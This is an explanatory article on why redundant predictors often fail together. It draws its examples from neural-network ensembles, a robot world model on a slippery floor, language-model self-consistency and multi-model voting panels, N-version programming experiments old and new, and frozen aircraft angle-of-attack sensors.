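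Disagreement in the full ensemble was more than seven times as high on the house numbers as on the familiar photographs. In BatchEnsemble it stayed close to zero, and its other results were almost the same as a single network's. A further test on handwritten digits suggested why. BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and gave nearly identical answers, even to unfamiliar images, so their agreement justified little more confidence than a single network's prediction.

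Even the full ensemble was right only 58% of the time on the corrupted photographs, and its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Disagreement among its members did indicate that its predictions were unreliable, but averaging those predictions did not recover most of the accuracy and calibration lost to the corruption.

Zamyatin and colleagues caution that BatchEnsemble's inventors got better results with larger networks and much longer training. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that the method also worked well on tabular data, matching a full ensemble's accuracy on a standard California dataset. The members of both ensembles disagreed very little on familiar cases, but when the data shifted, disagreement increased more in the full ensemble. Before taking agreement as a sign that a prediction is reliable, an engineer should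 check how often the members differ on inputs where they should disagree.

### A slippery floor

The shifts so far changed the networks' inputs, such as the shape of a car or the variability of the ocean. Researchers call this *covariate shift*. In *concept shift*, the rule that links inputs to outcomes changes, even though the inputs may look ordinary. For example, when a floor becomes slippery, the same push from a robot sends an object farther.

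Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement would reveal such changes. They studied a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions so that the robot can try out plans before moving. In their simulated task, a round pusher slides a T-shaped block across a surface. A ready-made vision network with fixed ("frozen") weights turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features. A second network, the predictor, uses the features of the last three images, along with the pusher's position, velocity and actions, to predict the features of the next image.

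The researchers trained three predictors with the same design. A difference between two lists of features has no obvious physical meaning, so they also trained a small network to convert features into the block's position. This let them measure errors in pixels and check whether disagreement between lists of features predicts mistakes about where the block will be.

On familiar cases, disagreement tracked physical error, at least for predictions one step ahead. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, close to the figures for cars and sheets. Part of this came from the block's motion, which increased both error and disagreement, but the correlation was still 0.41 among cases with equal motion. A planning robot needs to look further ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into it, and when this was done the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

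Khan and Šiljak then ran 200 simulations in pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting position and actions, but something changed midway through one of them. The predictors still received real images and predicted one step ahead. The table compares error and disagreement in the changed run with those in the unchanged run.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
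| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| The pusher grips the block more strongly | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Something shoves the block by 80 pixels | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| The lighting changes | No physical change | 1.13 times |

On the slippery floor, errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm that goes off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

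The figure for the shove needs careful interpretation, because no predictor could have foreseen the shove and the images had not yet changed. But two steps later, when the displaced block was plainly visible, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level.

The predictors did not disagree about the slippery floor, even though the features they received from the vision network contained evidence of the change. The researchers tested for this evidence by training a simple classifier on the same features. Given one example from a slippery floor and one from a normal floor, the classifier rated the slippery one as more likely to be slippery 77% of the time.

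The researchers then tested whether the predictors used that evidence. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels over the three images. Replacing the two earlier images with copies of the latest one removed this movement, but changed the prediction error by less than 3%. When the researchers used earlier images from a different run instead, the error rose by 6 to 65%. The predictions therefore depended on the earlier images, but the predictors made little use of how the block had moved between them.

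Their training explains this behavior. On the normal floor, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the latest image and the next action were nearly enough to predict the result. The friction never varied, and nothing in the data rewarded a predictor for estimating how fast the block was sliding. All three failed to predict the sliding on the slippery floor for the same reason, much as Young's networks all gave a probability of 50% for a coin they had no evidence on.

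This explains why disagreement didn't rise better than it explains why disagreement fell. The block moved more on the slippery floor, which should have increased disagreement, and the fall was even clearer when the researchers compared cases with equal motion. They interpret disagreement as a measure of how familiar the images look, but don't establish why the slippery-floor images would look more familiar than usual.

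The study covers one simulated task and one type of world model. The three predictors had about 5% as much training as the published version of the model, so they might disagree less with more training. But the published version ignored the block's motion too, and every pair of predictors led to the same conclusions as all three together. Khan and Šiljak don't claim that disagreement fails in every world model, and a model whose vision network is trained along with its predictor may behave differently.

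Comparing the predicted features with those of the image that arrived worked better than measuring disagreement. The gap between the two sets of features doubled on the slippery floor. After the 80-pixel shove, an alarm based on this gap went off in 85% of runs, compared with 6% for one based on disagreement. However, the robot can measure the gap only after it has moved, which may be too late if the first mistake is serious.

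### Agreeing outside the training data

Members can also err together because of their design. Many networks use a building block called ReLU, which makes their output a chain of straight segments. Within the training data, the segments can be short enough to follow a curve closely. Beyond the data, the last segment continues straight indefinitely.

Three such networks could be trained to square numbers between 0 and 2. The curve has a slope of about 4 near 2, so the networks' last segments might have slopes of 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9. For an input of 5, they would output about 15.1, 15.4 and 15.7. These predictions agree to within 0.6, but the right answer is 25. They are close together because different random starts change the slopes only slightly, and all the segments stay straight.

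In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble of ordinary networks on a quantity that falls with the square of distance. At distances outside the training data, the ensemble had an average error of 2.42, and the disagreement among its members was only 9% of its error. The researchers attribute the agreement to the members' shared architecture, which led all of them to extend straight lines in the same direction.

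Disagreement was a little more informative in another of their tests, on a wave that stays between −1 and 1. Outside the training data, six networks were off by more than 4 on average, and their disagreement was about a quarter of that error. Anyone who knew the wave's limits could have rejected many of these answers without looking at disagreement.

### Would more varied members help?

Khan and Šiljak argue that more variety among their predictors would not have solved the problem. Different random starts can change how members generalize from the inputs they use. But if no member uses the block's motion, unusual motion won't make any of them give a different answer. This is a strong argument about random starts, but they did not test other kinds of variety, which they list as a future experiment.

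One possibility is the randomised prior, a method from Osband and colleagues' 2018 work on Bayesian ensembles. Each member gets an extra network with random weights that training never changes. The trainable part learns to compensate for the random part on the training data. Nothing forces it to do so elsewhere, so the members' answers differ there. In the example of squared numbers, this could make the members disagree where they had wrongly agreed, although the engineer would still have to choose how large to make the random parts.

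A randomised prior might even help on the slippery floor, because an untrained network responds to everything in its input, including motion that a trained predictor has learned to ignore. However, McAfee and Barnes report that ensembles with better theoretical guarantees have not beaten ordinary ones in practice.

In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues proposed training ensemble members to agree on the labelled examples but disagree on unlabelled ones from outside the training distribution. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can label them all correctly using only the ground. A second network trained to give different answers for unlabelled photographs of cows on beaches must rely on another feature, such as the animal's shape. The two networks then disagree on the cases that the training photographs left ambiguous.

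This method needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs, or something like them, in advance. Beach photographs wouldn't help a robot whose floor may become slippery. Disagreement among the members shows that the labelled data allow more than one answer, but because the engineer has trained them to disagree, its size doesn't show how likely each answer is to be wrong.

In 2023, Taiga Abe and colleagues examined nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers and several ways of making their members differ more on ordinary inputs. More diversity often helped ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large ones worse. Strong networks already get most familiar cases right, so making them differ more mostly means making some of those answers wrong or less confident.

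A better way to get variety is to use members with different architectures or inputs, so that they don't all have the same weaknesses. Rocha and colleagues also tried a network built from sine functions on the wave. Its error outside the training data was between 1.1 and 1.3, compared with 2.33 for a ReLU network. Both were wrong, but the sine network continued in waves and the ReLU network in a straight line, so an ensemble containing both would probably have disagreed more than copies of a single network.

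Building in the right knowledge can make an ensemble's members accurate as well as different, but it protects only against changes that the engineers anticipated. For the quantity that depends only on distance, Rocha and colleagues designed an ensemble whose predictions could not vary with direction. In directions missing from the training data, its error stayed at about 0.05, which was smaller than the disagreement among its members. At new distances, where it had to rely on ordinary learned segments, its error was 4.88, larger than the ordinary ensemble's.

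A usefully different predictor for the robot would take the block's motion into account. Khan and Šiljak suggest giving the predictor that motion directly or having it estimate friction from recent events, as one existing walking robot does using about half a second of its own movements. Training on floors with different friction would probably fix this failure too, but the next failure may involve something else that never varied in training, such as the block's weight.

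A drawback of mixed ensembles is that members with different inputs will disagree on many familiar cases because some have less information, as a forecaster with only a barometer disagrees with one who also has a satellite picture. An engineer who wants to use their disagreement as an alarm must first measure how much of it is normal, and must still test the alarm on the kinds of changes the system is likely to encounter.

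## Experiments with language models that answer the same question

Researchers have tried two ways of checking a language model's answer, using thousands of questions with known answers. One is to ask the same model repeatedly, and the other is to ask different models once each. Suppose nine out of ten answers to a hard chemistry question agree. If all ten came from one model, repeating the question can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Asking ten different models might reveal it, unless the other models make it too.

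### Repeated answers as a measure of confidence

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In 2023 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used this in a method called *self-consistency*. They had a model reason through a problem several times and kept the most common final answer. Ding points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) that the method was meant to make answers more accurate, but engineers later began to treat the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Some systems use this share to decide whether to pass a question to a more expensive model or decline to answer. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tests a version that applies the same idea to an AI agent's decisions.

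Matching numbers or letters are easy to count, but sentences can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues therefore proposed grouping the answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups, a measure called *semantic entropy*. For example, a model asked ten times for Australia's capital might word every answer differently, with seven answers meaning Canberra and three meaning Sydney. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives 3.3 bits of entropy, the maximum for ten answers, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.88 bits. If all ten meant Sydney, the semantic entropy would be zero, which suggests certainty even though the answer is wrong.

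*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a 2025 test of semantic entropy by Hexiang Tan and colleagues. When a model's wrong answers varied, semantic entropy rated a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 88% of the time. When all 15 samples repeated the same mistake, it did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It could not have done much better, because identical answers have zero entropy, the lowest possible score, so no right answer could be rated as more certain.

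### An audit of 265,000 answers

Ding measured how well the consistency of a model's answers to the same question predicts whether the model is right. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

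Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was always positive, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. At a correlation of 0.20, a randomly chosen question that the majority got right has higher agreement than a randomly chosen one that it got wrong only about 60% of the time, compared with about 85% at 0.59.

The table shows how much strong agreement improved the odds on the science questions.

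| Model | Majority right on all questions | Majority right when at least 80% of answers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |

On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. These figures imply that its answers agreed this strongly on about 83% of the questions where the majority was right and 71% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. Ding did not test the cause but suspects the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which can concentrate the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

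Many of the confident mistakes recurred when someone else ran the test. On 28% of the science questions, everyone who tried GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with strong agreement, although typically only two or three people tried each question. Some of these questions may have had wrong answer keys, since a few looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

The order of the options also produced some of the agreement. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A model that favors certain positions can answer "C" fifty times in a row almost regardless of the content of option C.

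Agreement was more useful for saving money. A program that stopped collecting answers once they agreed would have needed 60% fewer than one that always collected 50, with the same error rate.

### Newer models and models that reason

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't write out a long chain of reasoning unless asked, so these results may not carry over to current models. Ding also asked newer models from Anthropic 48 of the science questions, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6's majority answer was correct on 63% of all the questions and on 80% of those where its answers strongly agreed. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose only from 58% to 64%, and its answers strongly agreed on 88% of the questions. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions, and neither model is the newest any more.

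Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning more directly. Models in the open-weight Qwen3 family can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights, so the experiment could change only whether the model reasoned. Two sizes of model answered each question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond.

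A reasoning model that gets a question wrong is therefore more likely to repeat the mistake, which makes it harder to outvote. But reasoning also makes mistakes rarer, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors a single answer would have made, whether or not the models reasoned.

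Agreement also remained a fairly good way to rank answers. With reasoning on, right answers had more agreement than wrong ones 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Without reasoning, the range was 87% to 96%.

Even when agreement ranks answers well, the probability that a strongly agreed answer is right also depends on how often the model is right overall. Suppose strong agreement accompanies 95% of a model's right answers and half of its wrong ones. A strongly agreed answer then has a 66% chance of being right if the model is right half the time, and a 94% chance if it is right 90% of the time. Someone who sets an 80% agreement threshold on easy questions and then uses it on hard ones will accept many more errors than expected.

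Voting selects a model's most common answer, so it can make the model less accurate on questions where that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among many samples will almost never be right. Althoubi cites Utkarsh Bahuguna's finding that voting reduced accuracy on 57% and 66% of GPQA Diamond questions for two models.

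### Different models, the same mistakes

Asking other models the same question should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using data from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

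Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so the graders in this study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company.

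Random picking is too low a baseline, however, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question.

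Kohli found that nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes, and checked how much of this was due to some questions being harder than others. The judges were all right on 290 of 1,000 sentence pairs and all wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of that gap.

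Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number, to 1.94.

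The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, who were divided over many of the pairs. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

In Chen's much larger panel, 67 models from 21 providers answered 330 problems from MATH-500, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Calculations based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The predictions matched the observed rate for two models but underestimated it by more as the panel grew.

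In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen wrongly concluded that joint failures were 32 times as common as predicted. Chen had calculated the prediction from the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong marks, which was 0.53, instead of the correlation between the hidden, continuous factors that produce those marks, which was 0.78. The first correlation is lower because reducing a continuous quantity to "right" or "wrong" discards information.

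Stock-picking is an extreme case of shared error. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. In calm markets, when all three models recommended either buying or selling a stock, all three recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models worth 1.03 independent votes. The correlation is high almost by definition, since models that give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are either all right or all wrong. Their agreement reflected a shared tendency to recommend buying more than it reflected three separate judgments of the stock.

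### When a vote loses to the best model

A panel's majority can be less accurate than its best member if the members share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

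The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. Using it would therefore have been better on average than picking a model at random, but worse than using the best model. Identifying the best model requires a set of questions with known answers. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared mistakes lowered its accuracy far more than weak models did.

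Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the panel collectively "knows" the answer. That conclusion is too strong, because fifteen models guessing blindly among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often a panel contains the right answer, since some of its right answers may be luck.

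All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. Some of the five joint failures were due to the questions themselves. One question depended on an official resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and another concerned a point on which legal doctrine is contested.

Other panels have done no better against their best member. In Kohli's study, the best judge beat the panel on three of four tasks and practically tied on the fourth. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly changed the result. Chen tried all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, a panel's simple vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member.

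Models from the same family can also err together and outvote a more accurate model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) had 17 models vote on answers to questions about images, and the vote was 86.7% accurate, only slightly better than the best single model at 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the panel outvoted the best model even though that model was usually right. The paper attributes this to correlated errors among the five models that came from one family.

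### When other models do help

Voting works better when the models are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three different models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models. Voting among the different models was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more similar, the advantage shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

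A weak model can still be useful if it is right where the strong ones are wrong. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test with 359 bioengineering questions, the best panel of five models included a very small one and scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. But the researchers picked that panel after seeing how every combination scored on the same questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

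Before using a panel of models, an engineer would like to know which ones fail differently. Tieman and Markou tested whether ordinary text from the models could help predict this. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies together, which depends on how many patterns the replies share. After adjusting for the replies' length and the characters in them, they found that pairs with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated sets of questions. Differences in what the replies meant did not predict this once the researchers accounted for shared patterns.

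Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote, and slightly more right ones, than other equally capable panels.

Lower correlation helps less than people might expect, because a pair's joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation *r*:

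share of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers that share to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same reduction in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They used simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model is therefore usually a better choice than one that merely comes from a different company.

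### Using disagreement to find confident mistakes

Even when a panel of models is no more accurate than its best member, disagreement within the panel may reveal when that member is wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five small models of similar quality from different companies. They measured how similar in meaning one model's repeated answers were to each other, and then how similar they were to the other models' answers. Suppose a model's answers are 95% similar to each other but only 60% similar to the other models' answers. The model looks nearly certain, but the 35-point gap suggests that it may be wrong.

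The warning was most useful where repeated answers fail to reveal errors. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers had significantly larger gaps than right ones. Two answers from each of five models also gave a better overall measure of uncertainty than ten answers from one model.

The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. Two good summaries of an article may have little in common, so disagreement between them is weak evidence that either is bad. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a related method in which a second model reads the first model's answer instead of writing its own. If the second model gives the words of that answer a low probability, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

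The format of a question affects how often every model in a panel gets it wrong. Chen gave models 79 questions from GPQA Diamond twice, with and without the four answer options. Every model was wrong on 10 of the questions without the options, but on none with them. Removing the options made the questions harder, lowering average accuracy from 66% to 51%. It also removed the lucky guesses that nearly always lead at least one model in a large panel to the right answer on a multiple-choice question.

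Lucky guesses also limit how much we can learn about a single model from agreement. Althoubi gives the example of a model that correctly answers 38.6% of four-option questions. If it answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest, it must answer about 18% reliably and get about 20% more right by chance. More than half of its right answers are then lucky guesses, and no measure of its confidence can distinguish those from unlucky ones. Even a measure that perfectly separated guesses from reliable answers would rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 73% of the time.

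### Shared evidence and contradictions

Giving several models the same background material can make them more accurate and their errors more alike. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, first without help and then with a report of relevant evidence that was the same for every model. The share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81% on average. On a typical question, the share choosing the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%.

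On 11 of the questions, however, agreement increased while the majority was wrong. The share of questions that only a small part of the panel got right also rose, from 9% to 11%. A doctor who saw 33 of the 34 models agree would have good reason to trust the answer, but should not count them as 33 separate opinions about the evidence.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models about each of two opposite claims separately, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they must have made the same mistake.

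In the tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved at least 11% false. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore pass the check and still share many errors.

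## Redundant programs and aircraft sensors that outvoted the right reading

Panels of language models often fail together, and engineers faced the same problem decades earlier in machines designed to keep working when a part fails. Usually, three units do the same job, and a *voter*, which is a circuit or program, compares their outputs and passes on the one that at least two units agree on. Engineers call this *triple modular redundancy*. It relies on two units not failing in the same way at the same time, an assumption that Dick's radio announcer also makes about his computers.

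Suppose each unit works with probability *p*, independently of the others. All three work with probability *p*³, and exactly two work with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The voter needs at least two, so:

probability that the system works = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each unit works 99% of the time, the system works 99.97% of the time, so failures fall from 100 in 10,000 to about 3. But if each unit works only 50% of the time, the system is no better than one unit, and if each works 40% of the time, the system works only 35% of the time.

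The formula leaves out any fault that defeats the whole system at once. Such a fault might be a defect in the voter, a flaw in a design the units share, or a false signal that all of them receive. If it occurs once in a thousand cases, the system above fails 13 times in 10,000 instead of 3, and replacing the units with perfect ones would only reduce that to 10.

Physical parts tend to wear out at different times, so redundancy works well for them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study led by David Eckhardt, points out that this doesn't automatically hold for software. A program fails because somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, and every copy contains that mistake. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) therefore proposed *N-version programming*,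 in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer takes a vote among their outputs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor, a task they describe as a simple but realistic piece of missile defence. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

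Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to qualify. The test sets differed between programs, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the reference, or if the program crashed.

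Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs. Two of the 1,255 inputs caused eight programs to fail.

One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Given how often each program failed, they would probably never have failed on the same input if their failures had been independent.

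About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to determine whether three radar points lay on a straight line. Some students checked only whether the angle at one point was zero. They forgot that the points are also in line when the angle is 180 degrees, with that point between the other two. One program with this mistake failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

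Programmers working independently can make the same mistakes if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that every program handles 999 inputs in a thousand correctly, but 70% of programs fail on the remaining one. Each program then fails on 7 inputs in 10,000, about the average in the experiment. Two programs with that failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs if their failures were independent, but here they would fail together about once in two thousand. A majority vote among three programs would then fail more often than a single program, just as a jury is wrong more often than a single juror when the evidence is misleading.

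Voting helped the real programs considerably. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and three programs voting together failed on about 40. If their failures had been independent, three voting together would have failed on only about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have correctly expected an improvement but underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

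### The argument with UCLA

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that a proper development process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis criticized the students' work as a "casual programming process", and Joseph objected that 200 tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment. They agreed that such a process would not be enough for life-critical software. But the students' programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, although some of the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually difficult. Knight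 and Leveson also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. This makes sense if testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

The critics also had a contrary result from a UCLA study of six programs, in which the developers had removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counted matching mistakes, whereas a voter is defeated when programs fail on the same input, and quite different mistakes can cause such failures. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence at all.

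Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted any input on which two of the three programs were wrong, but Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if two programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it produces no result when somebody needs one. The better definition depends on the application. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, which is safe because a train can stop. A missile defence system, however, fails to stop the missile if it reaches no decision.

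The best answer to the critics came from the NASA study, in which four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. The researchers, including Kelly, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the idea that they failed independently. Voting again helped, cutting the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. It's still uncertain how far these results apply to industry, because all the experiments used students and fairly short programs. Almost twenty years after the original experiment, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

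Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming can look more reliable than it is when calculations assume that the versions fail independently. Their critics thought they had claimed more, but they did not conclude that the method never works.

### The same specification, forty years later

Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI has made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models. Each agent wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests.

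| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three voting programs | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |

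The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting removed a smaller share of their failures. More than half of the failures came from one very bad program. Without it, the programs would have averaged about 173 failures each instead of 387, so much of the apparent gain came from outvoting that one program. Voting is still useful if nobody knows beforehand which program is the bad one, since the worst group of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

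The shared mistakes were again in the geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for instance when the points lie almost in a line. Programs written in different languages shared this mistake too. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, in 81 the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

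A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model had written all three.

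### Two frozen sensors

Redundant hardware can also fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Investigators have since described in detail how water caused a similar failure in a set of sensors.

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. An Airbus A320 measures the angle with three small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. Its computers use the readings for automatic protections that normally stop a pilot from flying slowly enough to stall.

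On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France as flight 888T. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew had a list of systems to check in the air. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without properly covering the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), who were investigators at the French accident bureau (BEA), report in *Hands across the sea* that tests confirmed a high-pressure jet can push enough water into a sensor to jam it once the water freezes, and that a small amount is enough.

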